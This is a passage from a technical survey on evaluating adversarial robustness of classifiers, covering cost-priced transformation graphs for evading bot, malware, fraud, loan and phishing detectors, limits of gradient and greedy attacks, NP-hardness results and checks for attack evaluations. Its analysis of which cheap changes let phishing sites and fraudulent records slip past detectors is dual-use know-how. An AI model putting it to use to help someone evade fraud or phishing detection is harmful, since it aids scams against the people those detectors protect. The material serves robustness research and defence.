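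Their experiment used about 170,000 Android apps and two malware detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains certain components, such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weight more evenly over the features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. The researchers added code from harmless apps to malware and evaded both detectors with every app that their code-editing tool could process. (They left out the apps on which the tool failed, and they checked that the altered apps installed and started but could not test every function.)

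Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, as its designers intended. The altered apps otherwise differed little between the two detectors, and most took less than 100 seconds to alter. One piece of added code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by an L_p distance overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

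An L_p minimum is therefore too low if it relies on inputs that can't exist, as with the Twitter accounts, and too high if one easy action changes many features, as with the apps. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction factor will remove it.

### Building a transformation graph

Kulynych and colleagues describe the attacker's options with a transformation graph. Its nodes are valid inputs, and each edge is a permitted change with a cost. C(x, x') is the total cost of the lowest-cost path from x to x', and c* is the total cost of the lowest-cost path from x to any input that evades the classifier. An evaluator can build the graph in four steps.

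1. List the permitted changes. It is safer to list actions, such as buying a reply or registering a domain, than changes to single features, because one action may alter several features.
2. Price each change in a common unit, such as dollars or days of work. The price may depend on the direction of the change and on the current value of the feature.
3. State what the changes must preserve, and how to check it.
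4. Join each valid input to every valid input that one permitted change can produce. Nobody has to write out the whole graph, since a search program can generate the neighbours of each node when it gets there.

An input has to be valid only when the attacker submits it, so if two changes are valid together but not separately, the graph needs a single edge that makes both. Without that edge, the graph omits a route the attacker could take, which can distort the result. Continuous features need a grid of allowed values. A coarse grid makes the search faster but may skip a lower-cost evasion, in which case the minimum on the grid is only an upper bound on c*.

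The whole-number bot detector from the first section flags an account when 5 - 2a - b is above 0. Suppose that the operator can only add activity, and that each unit of a costs $4 and each unit of b costs $1. Four accounts evade with nothing to spare, in the sense that taking away any unit would bring the flag back:

| Account (a, b) | Steps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | -1 | $12 |
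| (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | $9 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 0 | $7 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | $5 |

Every other evading account adds activity to one of these, so it costs more than that one. The minimum cost is c* = $5, and reaching it takes five steps. An attack that minimised the number of steps would stop at three and return an account costing $9 or $12, about twice what the operator needs to pay.

Now suppose a seller offers one unit of a and one of b together for $2. The graph gains an edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which previously cost the operator $5 to reach. C is the cost of the cheapest path, so it falls to $2 for that account. Two more units of b then bring the score to 0, and c* falls from $5 to $4. No L_p distance, even with a separate weight for each feature, can represent this discount, because it applies only when the two changes are bought together.

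### Cost set against gain

Attackers differ in how much they can earn as well as in what they pay. Kireev and colleagues study this for tabular data, meaning records whose columns hold different kinds of information, such as an age, a salary and a type of phone. They define the utility of an attack as

utility = g(x') - C(x, x'),

where g is the attacker's gain if x' evades. The attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin τ. In most of their experiments the attacker can't change the gain, so the rule amounts to a budget of g(x) - τ for each record. With a margin of zero, a fraudster will spend up to $200 on a $200 payment and up to $2,000 on a $2,000 one. A single budget for all inputs can't represent this.

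Unlike most work on images, the study does not require the altered record to keep its true label. It requires only that the record be feasible, since an attacker who gets what they want within their budget is a threat either way. The researchers set gains and prices for three datasets:

| Records | Gain | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,400 Twitter accounts | number of followers | $2 for posts or replies, $0.025 for likes or retweets |
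| about 600,000 payments | amount of the payment | $0.10 for device type, $0.20 for email domain, $20 for card type |
| about 300,000 home-loan applications | size of the loan | from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for a false diploma |

Subtracting dollars from followers implies that each follower is worth $1 to the operator, which is itself a price that someone had to choose.

The loan data also include credit scores, whose price is not proportional to the change. In the study's model, an applicant pays a person with a perfect score of 1 to share their credit, and each payment moves the applicant's score halfway to 1. Going from x to x' therefore takes

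n = log₂((1 - x) / (1 - x'))

payments, which the researchers price at $10,000 each. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one payment, and so does a rise from 0.9 to 0.95. L_1 would charge five times as much for the first rise as for the second.

The attack repeatedly makes the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. On the payment data, its median cost equaled the minimum found by an exact search over the same graph. Its average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few of the adversarial examples cost more than 100 times the minimum.

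Against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, the attack succeeded on nearly every payment and earned an average of $125 each time. On the loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. The attacker's budget in those tests was at most $10,000, so the size of the loan, rather than the price list, determined almost all of the profit. The undefended loan classifiers were weak. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

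The researchers then tried adversarial training with two kinds of budget. Training against one fixed budget worked when the attacker had no more than that to spend. On the loans, it did little against attackers who spent in proportion to their gain, and these attackers earned more against some of the trained models (such as one trained with a budget of $4,000) than against the undefended model. Training with a separate budget for each record, based on the attacker's gain from it, reduced the success of both kinds of attacker. A defender who chooses the wrong kind of budget can therefore do worse than one who gets its size slightly wrong.

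They also tested a simple alternative, blanking out every feature the attacker can change. For Twitter accounts, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 per cent, so a more elaborate defence could improve on it very little. For payments, accuracy fell from 75.5 to 68.5 per cent, and for loans from 68.0 to 55.6 per cent.

### The exact cost of evading phishing detectors

Kireev and colleagues mostly report what attackers achieve within a budget. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) compute c* itself in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, using a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features each. Every feature is -1 (suggests phishing), 0 (neutral) or 1 (suggests a legitimate site), and the attacker can only raise values.

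The paper sets the cost of each change by how long it takes to have an effect. A change that a phisher can make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes weeks costs four. Time is scarce because the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Raise by one level | Raise from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
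| Surface | link targets, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of domain, traffic, DNS record | 4 | 8 |

A stricter version of the list forbids raising an infrastructure feature to 1 at any price.

The researchers trained four types of model: logistic regression, which is linear, and three that combine many decision trees (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost). They then ran uniform-cost search on 300 phishing sites that all four models detected. This search visits inputs in order of increasing cost, so it returns the lowest-cost evasion. The search stopped at a cost of 18.

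| Features available to the model | Price list | Median c* | Sites with no evasion up to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 30 | basic | 2 | none |
| all 30 | strict | 2 | none |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | basic | 2 | none |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | strict | 2 | none for logistic regression, 17 to 19% for the others |
| 7, surface only | basic | 1 | none |

The median costs were the same for all four models, although their accuracy with all 30 features ranged from 92.7 to 96.5 per cent. These medians cover only the sites for which an evasion exists. In each model's lowest-cost evasions, at least 80 per cent of the changes affected three features. For the gradient-boosted trees, these were the link targets, the certificate and how the page handles forms.

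One influential feature that costs little to change can undo the benefit of several that cost a lot. The set of eight features was meant to favour signals that are hard to fake, but it included the certificate, and nearly all the lowest-cost evasions began by changing it. Under the strict costs, the sites that could not evade were mainly those whose certificate already had the value 1, so this change was not available to them.

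Allagan and colleagues argue from these results that the lowest-cost permitted change limits how far any choice of model can raise the cost of evasion. Let c_min be the cost of that change. If a fraction α of the detected phishing sites can evade with one change at that cost, then at least a fraction α of the sites have c* no greater than c_min. If α is at least one half, the median c* is also no greater than c_min.

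The proposition is true but weaker than this conclusion, because α depends on the model. A classifier that ignored all the low-cost features would have an α of zero. The proposition explains the median of 1 for the surface-only models, where 62 per cent of sites could evade at a cost of 1. It doesn't explain the main result, the median of 2 with all 30 features, because c_min is 1 there and only about 31 per cent of sites could evade at that cost, too few to determine the median.

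The case for a floor that applies to every model therefore rests mostly on empirical results from four models, which the researchers trained in the ordinary way on one dataset. Kireev and colleagues show that adversarial training can make a model harder to evade without removing any features, though the model loses some accuracy. A phishing detector trained that way might have a higher median.

The dataset also dates from 2015 and lacks signals that newer detectors use, such as the visual similarity between a page and the site it imitates. The search is exact only for the changes in the graph, so a phisher who can also add harmless-looking content, or exploit errors in the software that extracts the features, may evade detection at a cost below the computed c*.

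### Prices that are wrong or out of date

The main objection to priced graphs is that the prices are guesses. Kireev and colleagues say they chose the $10,000 for a credit-score payment as an example. Prices also go out of date. Kulynych and colleagues took their figures of $2 for a post and $0.025 for a like from online services in 2018, and Kireev and colleagues used the same figures four years later. They list $0.025 as the cost of changing an account's average likes per post. If that is the price of raising the average by one, it is much too low for an active account, because an account with 1,000 posts would need 1,000 more likes, which cost $25.

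An L_p distance also relies on a guess about the attacker's costs. L_1, for example, assigns the same cost to a one-unit change in any feature, and the size of a unit depends on how someone happened to store the data. Recording salaries in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides the cost of a given pay rise by a thousand. An explicit list of costs at least makes the assumptions visible, so that others can dispute them.

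An evaluator can also work out how much errors in the prices matter. If every true price is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the listed price, then the true cost of every path, and therefore the true c*, is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the computed value. If every listed price is at or below the true price, the computed c* is a lower bound on the true c*. For this reason, Kireev and colleagues say that a defender doesn't need exact prices, only lower bounds on the attacker's real costs.

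Errors in some prices affect c* more than errors in others. In the bot example without the bundle, c* stays at $5 for any price of a from $2 upwards, because the cheapest path doesn't use a. Even a small error in the price of b changes c*, so b is the better one to check if there is only time to check one. If b costs $2 a unit, c* doubles to $10. At $3, the operator switches to (2, 1) and pays $11. However expensive b becomes, c* never exceeds $12, the cost of (3, 0).

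Allagan and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their own price list, mostly with the gradient-boosted trees:

| Change to the basic prices | Median c* |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| surface prices multiplied by 2, 3 or 4 | 4, 6 or 8 |
| semi-domain or infrastructure prices halved or doubled | 2 |
| certificate priced as semi-domain, all 30 features | 2 |
| certificate priced as semi-domain, 8 features | 3 |
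| every price multiplied by a random factor from 0.8 to 1.2 | 2 |

The figure of 2 is meaningful only for the surface prices used. The finding that evasion depends on a few surface features is more robust. The same three features ranked highest at every multiple of those prices, and they still accounted for 82 per cent of the changes when the prices were four times as high.

That last test also counts against the researchers' view that prices matter more than the model. At four times the basic price, raising a surface feature by one level costs 4, more than changing a semi-domain feature and as much as changing an infrastructure feature. If the attacker had chosen surface features only because they were cheap, other features should have replaced them. The model probably relies so heavily on these three that changing anything else has little effect. A model that relied on them less might cost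 more to evade.

Varying the prices can't reveal a change that is missing from the list. The bundle in the bot example lowered c* from $5 to $4 without changing any listed price, and a cheaper bundle would have lowered it further. Because a missing change can reduce c* by any amount, an evaluator with limited time may do better to look for more changes the attacker could make than to refine the listed prices.

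## Why gradient and greedy attacks give only an upper bound

With a cost function and a list of permitted changes, an evaluator can search for a low-cost evasion. Most attacks search locally. When the features are continuous, they follow the gradient of the classifier's score, and when the features are discrete, they try single changes and keep the best. The cost of any valid evasion they find is only an upper bound on c*, because the search may have missed a lower-cost one.

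A classifier with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose it flags an input when the score is above 0, and the score takes these values:

| x | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

The score follows straight lines between these points and keeps falling beyond -1 and 3. The original input is x = 0, and the cost is the distance moved. The nearest evasion is at x = -1, so c* = 1. But from x = 0 the score at first rises to the left and falls to the right, so an attack that starts there and goes downhill ends at x = 3.

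The error can be arbitrarily large. If the slope on the right were gentler and the score reached 0 at x = 300, the same attack would return 300, and c* would still be 1. Downhill search therefore can't guarantee a cost within any fixed factor of the minimum. The attack would also take the same steps as on the original classifier if the score on the left never reached 0, in which case 3 would be the minimum. Nothing the attack computes distinguishes this classifier from the original, so it can't provide a lower bound.

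### A single gradient step

The fast gradient method makes one change of a chosen size ε to every feature:

x' = clip(x + ε · sign(∇loss(x))).

The loss measures how poorly the classifier predicts the correct label, and its gradient, ∇loss, gives how fast the loss changes with each feature. The sign function keeps only whether the loss rises or falls as each feature increases. Clipping moves any value outside the allowed range, such as a pixel brighter than white, back to the nearest allowed value.

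For a linear classifier with two labels, this step is an exact attack under an L_infinity budget. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a short proof. A linear score changes most when every feature moves to its limit in the direction of its weight's sign, so if that change doesn't evade the classifier, no change within the budget does.

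For other classifiers, the slope at x may be a poor guide to the score further away. In the one-feature example, with a budget of 1, the method moves to x = 1, where the score is still 1.33, and reports failure although x = -1 is within the same budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that the method was meant to show how linear neural networks are, not to produce high-quality adversarial examples.

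The loss is also only a surrogate for the attacker's goal, which is a wrong label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Suppose the classifier gives one changed image probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two others, and gives another image 0.45 for the correct label and 0.55 for one wrong label. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first image, which has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), even though only the second is misclassified.

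### Many steps within a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for a fixed budget ε, repeats this step with a smaller size s and trims the result to the budget each time:

x_(i+1) = clip_ε(x_i + s · sign(∇loss(x_i))).

PGD can follow a curved score better than a single step can, but it still follows the local slope. In the example, PGD from x = 0 fails at budgets of 1, 2 and 2.9 and succeeds at 3. An evaluator who searches for the smallest successful budget will therefore report 3. The failures at smaller budgets don't establish a lower bound, because an evasion existed at every budget from 1 upwards.

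The step size adds a smaller error. With steps of 0.8 and a large budget, PGD passes through 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 before it first evades at 3.2. PGD also maximises the loss without regard to distance, so with a budget of 5 it continues to x = 5 unless the evaluator stops it at the first success.

Starting from random points within the budget can help. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) states that PGD succeeds if and only if its starting point lies in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, the set of points from which its steps lead there. At a budget of 1 in the example, the starting points run from -1 to 1, and those below -0.5 lead to the evasion at -1. That is a quarter of the range, so ten random starts find the evasion about 94 per cent of the time.

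With more features, the starting points that lead to an evasion can be a tiny share of the budget region. If ten features each had to start in the correct quarter of their range, about one random start in a million would succeed, and a search with 100,000 random starts would miss the evasion about nine times in ten.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points for each image. The final losses were similar, with no outliers. They take this to suggest that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients, but they say the experiment doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

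The mixed-integer study compared PGD's results with the true minimum perturbation for images of handwritten digits. PGD nearly always found an adversarial example when the minimum was small, but it succeeded less often as the minimum approached the budget. For images with the same true minimum, it also succeeded less often against networks trained to resist larger changes. An evaluator who uses PGD to compare two defences may therefore overstate the advantage of the one trained with the larger budget.

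### Repeated linear approximation

DeepFool looks for a short change directly, without a budget. For a two-label classifier with score f, it treats the score as linear near the current point, moves to where that linear score would be 0, and repeats until the label changes:

x_(i+1) = x_i - f(x_i) · ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖_2².

With more than two labels, it does this calculation for each rival label and moves towards the nearest approximate boundary.

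On the bot detector with score 5 - 2a - b, the gradient is (-2, -1) and its squared length is 5, so the first step is (2, 1). This is the exact L_2 minimum because the score is linear. In the one-feature example, the slope to the right of 0 is -2/3, so the step is 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3, which again leads to the wrong crossing.

DeepFool can miss the minimum even when there is no hill in the way. Take two features and the score

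f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - x_1 - x_2²,

with the original input at (0, 0). The slope with respect to x_2 is zero there, so the first step goes straight to (3, 0), where the score is 0 and the attack stops. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.5, 1.58), at a distance of 1.66. Moving along the boundary from (3, 0) in either direction would immediately shorten the distance, but DeepFool doesn't do this.

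### A penalty for failing to evade

Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the distance and a penalty together:

d(x, x') + λ · g(x').

Here g(x') measures how far x' is from evading. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label (the target), g is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score, or 0 if that difference is negative. This avoids the problem with cross-entropy, because g is 0 only when no other label scores higher than the target. The constant λ (written c by Carlini and Wagner, but renamed here to avoid confusion with c*) sets the weight of evasion relative to distance.

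No single λ suits every input, so the attack searches for a value for each input. It minimises the sum by gradient descent, then raises λ if the result fails to evade and lowers it if the result succeeds. It repeatedly halves the range of λ and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds.

If gradient descent always found the true minimum of the sum, this method would be exact. Every evading input has g = 0, so its sum equals its distance. If the input with the lowest sum evades, no other evading input can be closer.

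For the one-feature example, g equals the score when the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit moved right from x = 0 adds 1 to the distance and subtracts 2λ/3 from the penalty, so descent moves only if λ is above 1.5.

| λ | Gradient descent from x = 0 | True minimum of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | stays at 0, no evasion | x = 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | stays at 0, no evasion | x = -1 |
| above 1.5 | x = 3 | x = -1 |

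An exact minimiser would find the evasion at -1 for any λ above 0.5, but gradient descent never finds it, whatever value of λ the attack uses.

Carlini and colleagues computed the closest adversarial examples for a small digit classifier. In many cases, the closest example needed 30 or 40 per cent less change than the best one the attack had found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had begun by moving away from the closest example. Taking a small step towards that example before starting was enough for descent to reach it. Random steps didn't help much, which weakens the case for relying on random starts.

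When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others too, so taking the best result over all the wrong labels may leave much of the error in place.

### Greedy changes to discrete inputs

Discrete features can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a saliency-based attack uses the gradient only to rank them. It calculates how steeply the score changes with each feature, makes a permitted change to the highest-ranked one, then repeats both steps. But the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and the real change may be a jump from one category to another. Models built from decision trees have scores that change only in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no ranking.

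Hill climbing runs the classifier on every input that one permitted change can produce, so it needs no gradients. It moves to the input with the best score and discards the rest. Beam search keeps the best B inputs at each round instead of one. Kulynych and colleagues describe both as limited versions of best-first search, which keeps a queue of inputs it has reached but not yet explored and always explores the most promising next. Hill climbing limits the queue to one input, and beam search limits it to B. An unlimited queue lets the search go back to an earlier input when its current route turns out badly, but hill climbing and beam search cannot return to inputs they have discarded.

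In the priced bot example, a unit of a costs $4 and a unit of b costs $1, but a lowers the score by twice as much. Hill climbing on the score therefore adds two units of a, which brings the score to 1 for $8. One more unit of either feature is then enough to evade. The total is $12 if the attack still takes the largest drop and adds a third unit of a, or $9 if it takes the cheapest change that evades and adds one unit of b. The minimum cost of evasion is $5, for five units of b.

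A beam search that keeps two accounts per round doesn't fix this. After the first round it holds (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second round produces (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the search drops (0, 2), the only one on the cheapest route. Even a beam search that keeps every account would find the evasions (3, 0) and (2, 1) in the third round, and if it stopped there, it would miss the five-step evasion that costs $5.

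Ranking by the drop in score per dollar gives the right answer here, because b lowers the score by 1 per dollar and a by only 0.5. It fails if a costs $1.50. At that price, a lowers the score by 1.33 per dollar, so the attack buys three units of a for $4.50. But after two units only one point is left to remove, and a unit of b would remove it for $1, bringing the total to $4. The attack overpays by only $0.50 in this case, but a greedy attack that used the same ranking sometimes paid far more than the minimum.

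Hill climbing can also stop without finding any evasion. If posting more lowers an account's average number of likes, the first extra post may make the account look more like a bot, even though buying posts and likes together would evade detection. Hill climbing accepts only changes that improve the result, so it never makes that first change.

### Why no efficient attack is exact on every network

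Better local search can't remove the problem entirely, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists within an L_p budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Marro and Lombardi proved this by extending *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues considered the broader question of whether some input in a given range produces an output in a given range.

The proofs turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. 3SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Few complexity theorists expect such a method to exist.

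Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, give a construction with a single hidden layer, and a small rearrangement turns it into an evasion problem. Give each of the n variables a feature x_i, start with every feature at 1/2, and allow an L_infinity budget of 1/2, so that each feature can move anywhere from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each clause j, let t_j be the sum of its three terms, counting "not A" as 1 minus the value of A. The score is

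f(x) = sum over features of (1/2 - |x_i - 1/2|) + sum over clauses of max(0, 1 - t_j).

ReLU units can compute both parts, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, -z). Neither part can be negative within the budget, so the score reaches 0 only when both are 0. The first part is 0 only if every feature is exactly 0 or 1, and the second is then 0 only if every clause contains a true term. An adversarial example therefore exists within the budget exactly when the formula has a solution.

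For example, the clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or B or not C" are both satisfied when A and B are 1 and C is 0, so the score is 0. If A and C are 1 and B is 0, the second clause is broken and the score is 1. At the start, moving any feature up or down lowers the score by the same amount, so an attacker can't tell from the slope which of the 2^n combinations of 0 and 1 will work.

Marro and Lombardi use the same starting point and budget but count any value above 1/2 as true. Their network evaluates the formula with ReLU steps so steep that each can rise completely between two neighbouring input values, which is possible because computers store inputs with limited precision. An adversarial example lies next to the original input if the formula has a solution, and none exists at any distance if it doesn't. An efficient attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed, however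 distant, would therefore solve 3SAT. So unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, no efficient attack can also guarantee coming within a fixed factor of the minimum distance on every ReLU network.

The original proof in *Reluplex* had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. The proof used an extra piece of network to force each input close to 0 or 1, but that piece also accepted every value in between. It also assumed that a solution would always be short enough to write down, which isn't obvious for real numbers. To fix this, Sälzer and Lange record which ReLU units are on and which are off, rather than the input itself. With those choices fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input efficiently.

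The difficulty comes from the number of linear programs, one for each on–off pattern of the ReLU units. A network with k units has at most 2^k patterns, so ten units give at most 1,024 linear programs and a hundred give at most about 10^30.

### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-completeness describes how the work grows over all networks in a class, including networks built to encode a logic puzzle. Marro and Lombardi say they chose these networks without considering how likely they are to arise in practice. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a similar theorem about finding the worst change within a box. It states that the problem is NP-hard for some setting of the network's weights, which training may never produce.

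Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. They conclude that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness. A simple rule, such as limiting the depth, is therefore unlikely to separate easy networks from hard ones. The result doesn't show that any given trained network is hard, and programs solve many large 3SAT problems from industry even though 3SAT is NP-complete.

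The theorem doesn't imply that heuristic attacks perform badly. On small networks, Marro and Lombardi found that the best result from a pool of attacks was on average only a few per cent above the true minimum. The theorem also shouldn't reassure a defender, because an attacker needs only one evasion at an acceptable cost and doesn't have to prove that the cost is minimal.

### Classifiers with efficient guarantees

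For some simple classifiers, an efficient attack provably finds the minimum cost. If the classifier is linear, the closed form from the first section gives this minimum under any L_p norm with p of 1 or more. Networks without ReLU units are also easy, because they are linear however many layers they have. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the standard verification questions about such networks are linear programs when the weights are known exactly. If each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, verification becomes NP-hard, even when the intervals are very narrow.

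Awasthi and colleagues go one step beyond linear scores, to polynomials of degree 2 such as the 3 - x_1 - x_2² that misled DeepFool. Given an L_infinity budget δ and n features, their algorithm does at least one of two things, with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants:

- it finds an adversarial example within C · δ · √(log n), where C is a constant
- it certifies that no adversarial example exists within δ.

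The algorithm first solves an easier problem, in which each feature's change is a vector of length at most δ instead of a single number. It sets the polynomial's sign so that positive values mean evasion, then maximises the polynomial over these vectors. This is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve efficiently to any accuracy. Ordinary changes are a special case, so the maximum over vectors is at least as high as the maximum over ordinary changes. If it is negative, no change within δ evades.

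Otherwise the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers by projecting them onto a random direction. The polynomial's average value over such projections equals the maximum over vectors, so the algorithm tries several and soon finds one whose value is at least that high. Some features may then exceed the budget, because random projections of n vectors occasionally produce large values. The factor √(log n) allows for the largest of them.

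For 3,072 features, √(log n) is about 2.8, but the theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't give a numerical factor between the two bounds. An evaluator doesn't need one, because the certificate gives a lower bound of δ, the measured size of any adversarial example gives an upper bound, and running the algorithm at several values of δ narrows the gap. A much better factor is unlikely, because it would also improve the best known approximation for quadratic programming, a long-studied problem. Under standard assumptions, researchers have proved limits on what efficient algorithms can achieve for that problem.

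Awasthi and colleagues also adapt the method to attack two-layer ReLU networks, but the theorem covers only the polynomials.

For neural networks, some researchers have instead proved that PGD converges. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora study two-layer networks during adversarial training, where PGD generates the adversarial examples. The usual surrogate loss is an upper bound on the classification error, so raising it does not always cause an error. Mianjy and Arora reflect the loss about the origin to get a lower bound on the error, and use PGD to maximise that bound.

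Replacing the common logistic loss with its reflected version also gives the attack a larger gradient when the classifier is confident. Let m be the correct label's lead in score. At m = 10, the slope of the common loss, log(1 + e^(-m)), has a magnitude of only about 0.00005, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow. The slope of the reflected loss, -log(1 + e^m), has a magnitude of nearly 1 at the same point.

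Mianjy and Arora prove that the PGD attack converges when it uses the reflected loss. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes of training data, they also bound the number of steps that the full adversarial training process needs, for a network of any width and any starting weights. Neither result gives the minimum cost of evading an arbitrary trained network. Sälzer and Lange's construction is a two-layer network, with one hidden layer, so unless P = NP, no efficient version of PGD can always find an adversarial example in a two-layer network when one exists.

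## Checking a heuristic attack when the true minimum is unknown

An evaluator who can't compute c* can still look for signs that an attack has gone wrong by checking properties that any competent attack must have, such as that a larger budget never makes evasion harder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists most of these checks, and includes each one because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations later found to be wrong. It also warns that some completely ineffective defences probably pass them all. An attack that fails a check therefore needs fixing, but even if it passes every check, the cost it reports is still only an upper bound on c*.

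### An unlimited budget

With no limit on cost, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every attack should succeed on every image. If one doesn't, the attack is flawed. Similar reasoning rules out some claims at finite budgets. An L_infinity budget of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) lets the attacker turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on identical grey images. On MNIST, the median L_2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a median minimum cost above 9 is impossible.

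Published work sometimes fails this check. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that the Adversarial Interpolation defence kept some accuracy against PGD with no limit on distance. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues found that one library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only 38 per cent of CIFAR-10 images in L_1, even though they counted success at any distance.

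The check needs more care when inputs must stay valid, because some inputs may have no valid evasion. The evaluator can lift the restrictions for a trial run and see whether the attack then succeeds.

An attack can succeed on every input and still have a cost far above the minimum. In the one-feature example from the previous section, gradient descent evades the classifier, but at three times the minimum cost. For attacks without a budget, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate.

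### More steps and more starts

An attack that stops too early overstates the minimum cost of evasion. The usual test is to double the number of steps. If more inputs now evade, or the same inputs evade at lower cost, the first run was too short. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that white-box attacks (those that use the classifier's parameters) generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255, but mentions one that needed a million. Query-only attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Few real attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is hard to justify as a model of the attacker.

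*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) passes this test, since the accuracy of its classifiers levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps. But an attack can also converge to the wrong point, as PGD does in the one-feature example, and running it for more steps won't help.

Restarting an attack from a new point can find lower-cost evasions that extra steps from the same start can't reach. Ten random starts are a common minimum, and the evaluator should record how the lowest cost found changes as the number of starts grows. If it is still falling, the search isn't finished. Even after it stops falling, there may be lower-cost evasions that are too hard to reach from a random start.

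### Pooling attacks for each input

Different attacks fail on different inputs. Suppose two attacks return these costs:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.33 | 2 | 1.33 |

An evaluator who picks the attack with the lower average cost reports a mean of 2, while taking the lower cost for each input gives a mean of 1.33. Pooling the attacks also raises the success rate. At a budget of 2, each attack succeeds on two of the three inputs, but together they succeed on all three. In practice, the strongest single attack often comes close to the pooled result.

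Pooling adds little if the attacks are nearly the same. For example, the basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. A better addition is an attack that works differently, such as a gradient-free attack or a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the target.

The gap between average and pooled results can be very large when the attacks change the input in different ways. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each run at 20 strengths. Even where average robustness had improved, the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

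### Rounding to whole pixel values

An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attacks rescale these values and work with real numbers, so they may return the equivalent of 117.4, which becomes 117 when someone saves the file. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, but an attack that minimises distance stops right beside the classifier's boundary, where even that small change can make the attack fail.

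Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 public tools with their default settings and checked whether the adversarial examples still worked after rounding. Fourteen tools lost some of them. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
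| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L_2 | 100% | 10% |
| ZOO | 58% | 6% |
| MIPVerify | 42% | 0% |

Eight of the 20 tools lost more than half of their successes. The tools attacked different models, most using 100 ImageNet photographs and some using MNIST digits, so the table isn't a ranking.

All of BIM's successful images still evaded the classifier after being saved, because BIM changes pixels by whole levels. When Bu and colleagues used another library's version of BIM, 90 per cent of its successful images stopped evading once saved. By default, that version searches between the original and the adversarial image for the exact boundary, which lowers the reported distance but produces images that mostly don't survive saving.

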